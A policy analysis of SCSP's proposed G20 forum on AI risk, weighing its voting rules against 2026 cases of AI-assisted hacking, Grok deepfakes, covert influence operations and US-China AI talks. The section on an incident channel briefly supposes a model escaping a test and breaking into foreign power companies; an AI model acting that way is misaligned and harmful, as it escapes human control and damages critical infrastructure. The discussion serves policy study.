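SCSP's main justification for giving companies a role was that they lead the development of generative AI. They know things about their models that governments do not, and they would have to implement many of the standards. A company may also find it harder to ignore a rule that it helped to adopt. The states' two-thirds of the votes and the expert committees were meant to limit the influence of company interests.

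SCSP cited the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, as a precedent. Companies join the ITU and help to write its technical standards, but only governments vote at its main conference, so it is a better precedent for letting companies participate than for giving them votes. The International Labour Organization is a closer match. Each member country sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes individually. Employers have had votes there since 1919 without taking over the organisation. But workers have as many votes as employers, whereas in FAIRR the people affected by AI would be represented only by governments and advisers.

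Companies can contribute their expertise without having votes. They had none when they attended the second day at Bletchley and made detailed promises at Seoul. Governments can also require disclosure by law, as some have begun to do, so that companies have to share what they know even if they dislike the forum's decisions. Giving companies seats, the right to propose changes and a duty to answer questions would provide most of the benefits SCSP wanted. It would also remove the need for a precise compute threshold and avoid most of the problems with majorities.

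### Votes for hosting more developers

A state's votes depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts, so it can gain influence by adding more. In the example, a seventh American company would raise the share of votes held by the United States and its companies from 36% to 39% under the top-up method, and from 22% to 26% under the base-vote method.

An existing group could also claim two seats by registering two developers, unless the rules prevented it. Google and Google DeepMind, for example, appeared as separate participants at Bletchley. A government could also found a developer itself. SCSP wrote of "private" companies, but its own example, Falcon 40B, was built by an institute that belongs to the Abu Dhabi government.

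This would probably change government behaviour very little. Governments already compete for AI companies because they want investment, jobs and military advantages, and a few extra votes on non-binding standards would add little to those incentives. France courted AI investors at the Paris summit without any votes on offer. A rule that counts each corporate group once would deal with the most obvious abuse.

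Fairness is a more serious problem. SCSP could reply that a forum should reflect who can carry out its decisions, and that a standard for frontier models achieves little if the United States and China reject it. The FSB also gives larger economies more seats, but it does not let them outvote smaller ones.

FAIRR's voting weights would matter most to countries that use AI built elsewhere and suffer its harms. Under the top-up method, India, Brazil and the African Union would each have less than 2% of the votes in the example. Alden and Chan describe the usual criticisms of "club governance", in which a small group makes rules that affect everyone. Critics say it excludes too many countries, encourages blocs to form and may provoke others to set up parallel organisations, which SCSP hoped to prevent. Giving every member state an equal vote would reduce these problems among members, but not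 for countries outside the forum.

### What would happen to a country that broke the rules

SCSP's proposal relied on political pressure and markets to punish countries with poor peer reviews, and cited Pakistan's experience on the FATF's grey list as a comparable case. But AI companies don't have the legal reasons that banks do to avoid a listed country.

The pressure would also be weakest on the United States and China, the members with the most votes. SCSP did not propose suspending members or taking away their votes. In 2023, reviewers would often have found little to review, because many members had no regulator with specific powers over AI.

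The best reply is that a review can be useful without a penalty. A government that wants good rules can learn from a review what it has missed. For example, most of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed lacked reasonably stable ways of reporting AI incidents, and many may have neglected to set them up rather than opposed them on principle. Members could also attach their own consequences, such as by considering the reviews when public bodies buy AI systems. A review by other governments would have much less effect on a member that had decided to ignore a standard.

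### One body or a network

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) opposes concentrating AI governance in one place. It argues that only a distributed network of organisations can keep up with AI development, and that governments should expand the existing network. FAIRR would also share the weakness of Fay's broad Digital Stability Board, since it would make one body responsible for crime, discrimination and foreign interference.

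SCSP's position is closer to theirs than the length of that list suggests. It also favoured "a series of tailored mechanisms", and it proposed FAIRR for only part of the problem, though it hoped that success would later allow a broader remit. A forum could also connect specialised bodies without replacing them. The need for speed is still an argument against FAIRR's voting system, because the 34 members in the example would have to agree on how to count votes and then settle each standard.

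### Why no government took it up

SCSP's timing was poor. G20 leaders met in New Delhi on 9 and 10 September 2023, days after the governance memo appeared, and did not meet in person again until November 2024. The remaining option was the British summit, a strange place to found a G20 body because four G20 countries were absent and India, not Britain, held the G20 presidency.

The British organisers had chosen a narrower subject. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* identifies the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of intent, as the summit's main product. Neither the summit nor the G20's later texts on AI created a standing forum with members and votes.

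SCSP had other priorities, and a forum with China was never the obvious centre of its programme. *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases A Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) presented SCSP's next major report as a strategy for strengthening the United States, expanding its alliances and rebuilding deterrence.

The plan also depended on American sponsorship, since SCSP had addressed it to the president and Congress. The Biden administration focused on testing and the network of AI safety institutes. The American G20 presidency in 2026 gave the Trump administration the best opportunity of any government to propose FAIRR, but it opposes new organisations to oversee AI development.

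## How a forum could handle misuse, societal harm and interference between states

No government took up FAIRR, but each of the three kinds of risk SCSP wanted it to handle led to an international case in 2026. Attackers broke into networks with cheap AI agents, users of the chatbot Grok published fake sexual images of real people, and Russian and Iranian operators used ChatGPT in covert political campaigns. Governments and companies responded without a standing forum on AI risk, so the cases give some idea of what such a forum could have added.

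### Cheap AI agents for hackers

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let an AI model search a network for weaknesses, try to exploit them and learn from its failures. Developers first built them for security teams to attack their own systems. The Record's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* describes Artex as currently the most prominent framework. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

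The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. The frameworks work faster and more thoroughly than a person, and they cost little to run because attackers combine them with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. But David Chismon, a senior expert at the agency, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

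Some of these attackers work for governments. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed about three-quarters were linked to states. That figure covers all kinds of cyberattack, and the share is probably much lower for ordinary fraud. Still, a company under attack often cannot tell at first whether the attacker is a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

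Two treaties deal with cybercrime. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its roughly 80 parties to criminalise acts such as hacking, and to keep a contact available day and night for urgent requests from foreign police. Russia and China have not joined it. The United Nations adopted a broader convention in December 2024, which takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it. China, Russia, Britain and the EU signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Neither treaty needs a special clause on AI, because breaking into a network is the same offence whichever tool the attacker uses.

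### What a forum could add against cyberattacks

The treaties mainly help police collect evidence after a crime, but a forum could help potential victims before the next one, starting with incident alerts. A useful alert would describe the tool, the weaknesses it looks for, the traces it leaves and how to stop it. It need not name the victim or the attacker. Security teams already mark such messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, colour labels that show how widely recipients may share a message, and a forum could adopt the same system. Alerts would be especially useful now because the current frameworks make a lot of "noise" in a network and are easy to detect, and the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

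Someone has to receive the alert and act on it. Besides the weakness in incident reporting, the World Internet Conference found clear gaps in emergency response, post-incident reviews and cross-border information sharing. Regular exercises would be an inexpensive way to find out which governments have a contact who responds to alerts.

The forum members' AI safety institutes could also run shared tests. They could build a practice network with known weaknesses, attack it with several downloadable models run in the same framework, and record how many weaknesses each model finds, how long it takes and what it costs. If they repeated this every month, governments would learn when a cheap model had become good enough to threaten, say, a typical hospital. Criminals could use the detailed results to choose a model, so the institutes would have to withhold some of them.

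Practical help for weaker states would probably prevent more attacks than alerts or tests. If ordinary security practice stops nearly all of these attacks, the countries most at risk are those that cannot afford it. An alert about an outdated server is useless to a ministry that has nobody to update it. Richer members could scan other governments' systems for known weaknesses at their request, lend them security staff and pay for the repairs. Politicians may be reluctant to fund this work because it is much less exciting than tracking frontier models.

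### Secrecy and downloadable models

Governments share their most sensitive warnings with few others. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued its own alert on AI and hacking in June 2026. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, as quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). A G20 forum would include Russia and China. Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, names both, along with Iran, as hostile states that target Britain's essential services. Britain would be very unlikely to tell them about a flaw that had not yet been repaired.

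The forum's alerts would therefore have to focus on weaknesses that already have a fix. This would not severely limit the forum in the present wave of attacks, because attackers are using weaknesses that defenders already know about. It would if AI agents began to break in mainly through unknown flaws.

A forum also can't recall downloadable models. Banning the frameworks would take a useful tool from honest security teams but not from criminals. The illegal resellers are a better target because they depend on stolen or fraudulently opened accounts. AI companies could tell one another which accounts resellers were using, and the forum could ask the countries where resellers operate to prosecute them.

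Members would argue over that request. In 2015 a group of UN experts drew up voluntary norms for state conduct online, which the General Assembly then endorsed. One is that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, so a government that tolerates a hacking gang can always claim that it did not know. Members would also disagree about alerts that named a particular downloadable model, because the developer's government might see them as attacks on its industry. Some would object to sharing evidence too freely, because the UN convention allows governments to request electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries, that could include criticising the government.

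Even so, SCSP was broadly right that governments want to prevent misuse by non-state actors. Governments can exchange a description of Artex and a list of repairs without settling any of these disputes.

### The fake sexual images made with Grok

In early January 2026, governments began to protest because users of the social media platform X were getting its chatbot, xAI's Grok, to undress people in photographs. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Fortune (2026) reported objections from Britain, Poland, France, India and the EU within the first week.

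The objections were similar, but governments acted on very different legal grounds. Insurance Journal's *Factbox* (2026) and The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) list many of the responses, including these:

| Government | Action in January 2026 | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| India | Ordered X on 2 January to remove the images and report back within 72 hours | Obscene content |
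| France | Prosecutors widened a criminal investigation of X | Criminal law on sexual deepfakes |
| Italy | Data protection authority issued a warning | Privacy law and, in some cases, criminal law |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok | Law against pornography |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok, then restored access the same month | Lack of effective safeguards |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January | Online Safety Act |
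| EU | Ordered X to keep all its documents on Grok | Law on online platforms |

The possible penalties varied just as much. Offenders in France faced up to two years in prison, according to Global Government Forum's *Governments take action against Grok AI tool over sexualised images*. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global backlash over Grok generated explicit deepfakes*, Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. By mid-January only Indonesia and Malaysia had suspended the service, and Britain had announced a plan to ban "nudification" apps, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*.

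On 9 January, Grok's image features were limited to paying subscribers, who could still use them to undress women in images. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tracking regulator responses to the Grok undressing controversy*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* presents the affair as another reason for international AI regulation.

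The company changed its product 12 days after India's notice, without any forum being involved. This counts against the idea that governments always need one to influence a large company. Nobody can tell which government's action mattered most, but pressure from several of them at once, on separate grounds, was evidently enough. The formal procedures took much longer. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing news of its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

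### What a forum could add for victims of fake images

After X's announcement, every regulator needed to find out whether the new restriction worked. A forum could have organised one test for all of them. Testers would send Grok a fixed set of requests in many languages, using photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, and publish the share that succeeded. They could repeat the test after each update and apply it to other image tools. They would need legal permission and strict rules for anything involving children, because creating such images of children is a crime in many countries, even for a test.

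The regulators could also have sent X a common list of questions. Instead, each had to find out separately how the feature worked, who had approved it and how many images it had produced. Privacy and criminal procedure would have limited what they could share, but X could not easily have given different accounts to the seven governments if they had compared its answers.

After that, members could agree on a narrow minimum rule. Their laws would forbid realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and all sexual images of children. Victims in every member country would have a quick way to get images removed, even from a website based in another. A peer review could then measure how long removal took.

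Existing treaties leave a gap that such a rule could fill. The UN cybercrime convention covers the sharing of intimate images without consent, but it defines these images as recordings that were private when they were made. A faked image has no private original, so it does not fit that definition well.

The rule would be most useful against small services. X has offices, advertisers and a reputation to protect, whereas the maker of an undressing app may have none of these in the countries where its victims live. A joint notice from many regulators could persuade app stores and payment companies to drop the app. Platforms can also block copies of known images. Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Such measures help less with a newly generated image, which won't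 match any image on file.

Members would still disagree about speech and about who may punish an American company. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* mentions criticism that the British law erodes free speech rights in the United States, and a challenge to it in the US courts over another case. Governments that ban pornography would want a wider rule. Others would worry that it could cover satire, since unflattering fake pictures of politicians are often satirical.

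### Do states agree on preventing discrimination?

SCSP's memo says that countries "generally agree" on the need to prevent harms such as discrimination, and forecasts "at least partial agreement" on common rules. The response to Grok supports the forecast for one kind of harm, sexual images of people made without their consent. Governments as different as those of Indonesia, India, France and Britain all found the images unacceptable. The United States had already passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

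But the governments in the table appealed to decency, privacy, consent or the protection of children, and none relied on a law against discrimination. They could agree that the images had to be removed because they did not first have to agree on why. That kind of agreement is a good basis for a rule on fake images, but it shows little about their views on equality.

The treaty that SCSP cites, the international convention against racial discrimination, would not have settled the matter either. More than 180 countries have joined it, but it does not cover discrimination by sex. A separate convention on discrimination against women does, and the committee that monitors it treats online violence against women as a form of discrimination. Among G20 members, the United States signed the women's convention in 1980 but has never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia joined on condition that Islamic law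 would prevail in any conflict.

The disagreement is greater over biased algorithms. Suppose a hiring system rejects far more black applicants than white ones, although nobody designed it to. The racial discrimination convention defines discrimination by its "purpose or effect", and EU law also bans rules that look neutral but put a group at an unjustified disadvantage. In April 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to give low priority to enforcing such bans. An American and a European regulator could therefore accept the same test results for the system and still disagree about whether anything was wrong with it.

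SCSP's claim therefore holds for clear abuses of identifiable people but is doubtful for statistical bias, which SCSP used as its example. A forum seeking quick results would start with fake images. It could also develop shared methods for measuring bias and let each country decide how much bias its law allows.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October 2026 that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. It named the Russian operation Dark Clark, after an invented person, Mia Clark. The operators used her name to run a "Social Research Center", which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the local researchers they hired apparently did not know they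 were working for Russians.

Much of the centre's published work was honest research. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to forge documents that looked leaked and to script fake audio recordings. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

The operators' most successful trick began in Peru. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that, by their own account, the operators used a fake email address in May 2026 to pose as a regional education authority. They asked schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that at least one school did so.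 According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish outlet took up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on its six-point scale of impact, the highest rating for any campaign it had disrupted.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, to small and medium-sized publications. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention, but one of the outlets that ran the articles had almost two million Facebook followers.

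### Establishing who was responsible

Attribution means establishing who was behind an operation. In the Russian case it has three parts, and the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before.

1. **Place.** The users wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian and hid their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in Russia, and this is the firmest of the findings.
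2. **Organisation.** The operators claimed credit for actions that other investigators had linked to Politology, a Russian influence network also called "the Company". They also asked ChatGPT about it repeatedly. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation ran both operations, as Lautman, in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, explains.
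3. **State.** Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado (2026), in *Sixty Russian agents identified*, used 1,431 pages of leaked files to show how Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took control of Politology after its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in 2023. The service paid the network through two front companies. The SVR did not respond to questions.

Because the uncertainties multiply, an investigator who was 80% sure that Politology ran Dark Clark, and 80% sure that the SVR would have directed such an operation, could be only about 64% sure of both. The leaked files also predate the campaign. The main set ends in November 2024, and the schools received their emails in 2026.

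OpenAI found that some of the operators' reports claimed credit for events the operators had not caused, presumably to impress their superiors. This weakens the link to Politology, because that link rests partly on the operators' claims.

Proof of state support would not necessarily make Russia legally responsible. Under the usual rule, a state is responsible for what a private group does on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for all the acts of the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed and trained, because it had not controlled the particular operations. The Iranian campaign may have had no government behind it. OpenAI thought it looked like the work of a company for hire.

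Few governments would wait for proof beyond doubt, and the UN norms of 2015 do not require it. They say that accusations against states should be substantiated, but set no standard of proof. A forum could ask analysts to state their confidence in each of the three parts separately, so that a strong finding about place is not mistaken for a finding about the state.

### Where interference ends and speech begins

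International law forbids states from coercing each other on matters that each may decide freely, such as its choice of government. Propaganda seldom coerces, so most influence campaigns don't break this rule. The main UN treaty on civil rights also gives people the right to receive ideas "regardless of frontiers". For example, Russia is free to openly fund a broadcaster that criticises Ukraine, and an Argentine journalist is free to agree with it.

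OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) draws a more useful line by defining covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to affect opinion or politics that conceal who is behind them or what they intend. Under this definition, an operation can be covert even if everything it publishes is true. The definition fits both the Social Research Center, which was deceptive about its ownership, and the August 2026 campaign that OpenAI's report describes. The Russians behind that campaign promoted an institute in Israel that listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) experts, none of whom had heard of it, according to CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

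A rule against concealment is much safer for a forum than a rule against false or harmful content, because officials would not have to decide which opinions are true. Dissidents and whistleblowers also hide their identities, so the rule should apply only to operations that a government runs or pays for. But that requires showing that a government was behind an operation, which is the part for which evidence is weakest.

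Argentina's experience shows the danger of going further. According to leaked files that journalists reported on in April 2026, Politology had set aside about $283,000 to place at least 250 articles in more than 20 Argentine outlets in 2024. Editors denied involvement, and nearly all denied taking money. Two sources told openDemocracy, one of the investigating outlets, that intermediaries claiming to represent local businesspeople had paid them, as MercoPress (2026) reported. Days later, President Javier Milei's government revoked the press credentials of several outlets, and some of their reporters could not enter the presidential palace. The Buenos Aires press union accused the government of trying to silence critics, according to IntelliNews' *Argentina revokes press credentials amid probe into alleged Russian disinformation network* (2026).

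If a forum had endorsed the accusation against Russia, Milei could have cited its findings to justify these measures. A forum would therefore need to separate findings about a foreign sponsor from any about local journalists. Members would disagree sharply, because some governments regard unwelcome foreign reporting as interference in itself, while others would see an international body that rules on speech as the greater threat.

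### Why the accused may sit at the table

Russia and Argentina both belong to the G20, so an Argentine complaint against Russia would come before a body that includes Russia as a full member. Iran, Peru, Bolivia and Ukraine are outside the G20 and would have no seats under SCSP's plan unless they became home to a large enough AI developer.

A government accused of running an influence operation is the only party that can stop it, and it can do so quietly, without admitting anything. It may also have a real defence, for example that a commercial firm was responsible. Most large states have run influence operations at some time, so an accuser has an interest in rules that would treat it fairly if it were later accused.

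Russia's behaviour so far gives little reason for optimism. When Argentina announced in June 2025 that it had uncovered a Russian network, the Russian embassy replied that the two alleged leaders were not registered as residents and asked for clarification in a note (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Argentinian intelligence uncovers Russian influence and disinformation network*, 2025). After the leak in 2026, the embassy called the accusations "baseless" (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). An accused member would also want to see the evidence, and could learn from it how to avoid detection.

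The accusing government may not be reliable either. Argentina's intelligence service said it had reported the network to the courts in October 2025, but openDemocracy's *Russia tried to discredit Milei in Argentina* found no trace of such a report. A forum that let both governments answer written questions might at least establish facts such as whether that report was made.

### The Russian case in an imagined forum

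Suppose that a forum with a small staff and a contact in each government had existed in June 2026, and that OpenAI had noticed the Russian accounts then. The case might have gone as follows:

1. **Alert.** OpenAI bans the accounts and sends the staff the fake email address, the name of the research centre and copies of the forged documents. The staff warn Peru, Argentina, Bolivia and Ecuador that someone is impersonating officials. The alert does not mention Russia.
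2. **Containment.** Peru tells its schools to confirm unusual instructions by telephone. The EU's contact warns Poland that the school events were a trick, ideally before a newspaper writes about them.
3. **Police inquiry.** Peru treats the impersonation as a crime and asks the Russian police to identify the users. Russia reports that it has found nothing, or does not reply.
4. **Assessment.** Analysts from countries with no part in the dispute compare OpenAI's evidence with the leaked files. They are confident that the users were in Russia, consider a link to Politology plausible, and find no proof that the SVR ordered this operation.
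5. **Hearing.** Argentina asks for a discussion. Russia receives the findings, without the details that would reveal sources, and has a month to answer. It denies everything.
6. **Closure.** The staff close the file once the accounts and the centre are inactive, every affected government has a warning, and the findings and Russia's answer are public. They reopen it if the operators return.

The forum would be most useful in practice during the first two steps, which don't require members to agree about Russia. In reality, OpenAI did share information with the relevant authorities. The forum would add a known way to reach governments that an American company may not normally deal with, and a duty to follow up.

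The fourth and fifth steps would be much harder. If the forum worked by consensus, Russia could stop the analysts from publishing anything, unless members had agreed in advance to let them publish on their own authority. The main witness would also be a company that has commercial interests, sees only what happens on its own service and, under SCSP's plan, might have a vote.

An alert about foreign interference can also reach the people behind it. In July 2024, according to Layan and colleagues, seven Politology specialists went to Bolivia to help President Luis Arce and set up a working group inside his communications ministry. They planned smear campaigns against his rival Evo Morales. Because the Bolivian government was the operators' client, warning it would have alerted them too. A forum of governments has no obvious way to help when foreign interference targets the opposition.

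### One body or several

The imagined case partly supports SCSP's argument for a single body. It begins as impersonation, an ordinary crime, and may end as a dispute between two states. If separate organisations handled the two stages, the second would have to collect the evidence again, and an official might leave the file with the wrong organisation for months. Prigozhin's network passed from a businessman's control to an intelligence service's while many of the same people kept doing the same work. The same difficulty arises when criminal and state-sponsored hackers both use Artex.

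The connection can also do damage. If any alert about a crime could become an accusation against a government, governments with something to hide have a reason to delay all alerts. Interpol, the international police organisation, avoids this problem because its constitution forbids political, military, religious or racial activities. This rule helps police forces from hostile countries keep exchanging information about murderers and thieves, though governments have often tried to abuse the system.

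With a single body, a dispute over one issue also puts cooperation on the others at risk. If an AI forum suspended Russia for interference, as the FATF suspended it over Ukraine, the forum would also lose its contact for ordinary fraud and hacking from Russian territory. The prospect of losing help against criminals might persuade a country that needs it badly to stay and cooperate on interference, but it gives Russia little reason to do so.

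Because the evidence of crime and of suspected interference overlaps, it would be better for one technical team to receive reports of both and send out warnings that never name a state. A separate group of diplomats could take up accusations, with a rule for when the technical team hands over a file. The alerts would then continue even if the diplomats quarrelled or expelled a member. This is close to the network that Kerry and colleagues prefer, but with a firm connection at the one point where SCSP's argument is strong.

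Of the three problems, societal harm has the weakest case for being handled by the same body. States may sometimes use fake sexual images to humiliate opponents, and such a case could go to the technical team. But the typical offender in the Grok affair was an ordinary user, and the officials who responded were mostly communications regulators, privacy authorities and prosecutors. They need shared tests and a quick way to remove an image, and would gain very little from waiting for states such as Russia and Argentina to resolve a dispute.

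## United Nations bodies, the US-China channel and other rival venues

A G20 forum on AI risk would compete with several other venues. In 2026 governments held the first UN dialogue on AI governance, the United States and China agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, and France won support from six countries and ten companies for a new safety pledge. Membership varies widely across these venues, and only the UN dialogue is open to every country.

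### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members committed to creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in a non-binding agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 and limited both bodies to civilian uses of AI. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It must give governments one summary report a year, meant to inform policy without prescribing it. At the yearly Dialogue, governments discuss such findings with companies, researchers and civil society.

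More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, is a member.

This procedure gives the panel a broader mandate than the group of countries that nominated advisers for Bengio's other report. The limit of two prevents American or Chinese scientists from dominating it. But much of the most important evidence about frontier AI is inside a few companies, and the panel has no right to inspect a model, so it depends on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish.

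Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, while 117 countries voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The vote shows one advantage the UN has over the G20, since a majority can go ahead when a powerful member objects. A majority can appoint scientists, but it cannot make an American company give them access to its models.

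Governments held the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, alongside AI for Good, a yearly UN technology summit. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) reported that the summit had set a visitor record. The dialogue's rules call for its two co-chairs to write a summary, so governments did not have to negotiate a joint text. The first dialogue evidently did not produce a framework on AI risk, since the Secretary-General was still asking governments for one four months later.

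### The call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight as his suggested starting points.

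He was more specific the next day at the UN Security Council, where he called for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In his view, the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice. He also wanted AI companies held to account the way governments hold the makers of aircraft and medicines to account.

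A year is very little time for this. Governments took almost 17 months to go from promising a scientific panel to naming its members, and the UN took five years to adopt its cybercrime convention after deciding to draft it. A non-binding framework would be quicker to write than a treaty, but governments would resist the independent oversight most. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all of the persuading.

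The United States has not softened its position either. Four days before the Bridgetown summit closed, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

The Paris and New Delhi summits raised the question of whether developing countries' demands leave room for safety, and the Bridgetown summit showed that they can. Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier developer, put both access and catastrophic risk on the agenda. Participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips and more investment in the Global South's skills and equipment. They also supported an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

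### What the United States and China agreed in September

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version of the announcement calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese version calls it the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not limit the talks to systems more capable than people.

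The two texts also differ on the date. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They wrote of a "next" exchange because officials had already discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier. China's Commerce Ministry counted that as the first dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within the trade talks, but the Biden administration had sent officials to meet Chinese counterparts about AI in Geneva in May 2024, with no second round afterward.

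Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump was reluctant because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster described what Chinese officials wanted from the November session. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, negotiators had been short of time in September and left the details for later. The account lists three subjects:

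- **Grades of risk:** what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- **Reporting rules:** which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if it does not.
- **Wider participation:** how to make sure that other countries are heard.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for Washington, described a narrower agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention penalties for failing to report an incident. Both agendas include practical work that the AI safety institutes already do in a network without China.

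### Whether the dialogue met

Neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue by early December. China was already evasive in October, when a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman told a reporter to ask the responsible department when the dialogue would meet and who would attend, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). In the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued on 24 November that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The magazine still described the session as due that month. Officials may have met privately, but unreported talks cannot reassure other countries.

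Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described an hour of friendly talks during a dispute over AI chips. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Afterwards he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi urged both governments to address AI's security risks and keep people in charge of the technology, EconoTimes reported.

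Bessent's account is welcome but hard to assess, because it comes from a television interview and not a joint text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is "involved", even if an AI system made every judgement that matters. Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer statement in November 2024, when they agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

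### What an incident channel could do

The channel may be more useful than the dialogue. If an American company's model escaped from a test and began to break into Chinese power companies, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and could easily conclude that the US government had ordered it. Through the channel, the US government could tell them within the hour that it was an accident, which addresses to block and when the company expected to shut the model down. A summit declaration cannot do this, and the channel does not need any third country's agreement.

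The press compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but nuclear hotlines carry messages about events that both sides recognise, such as a missile launch. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which AI incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

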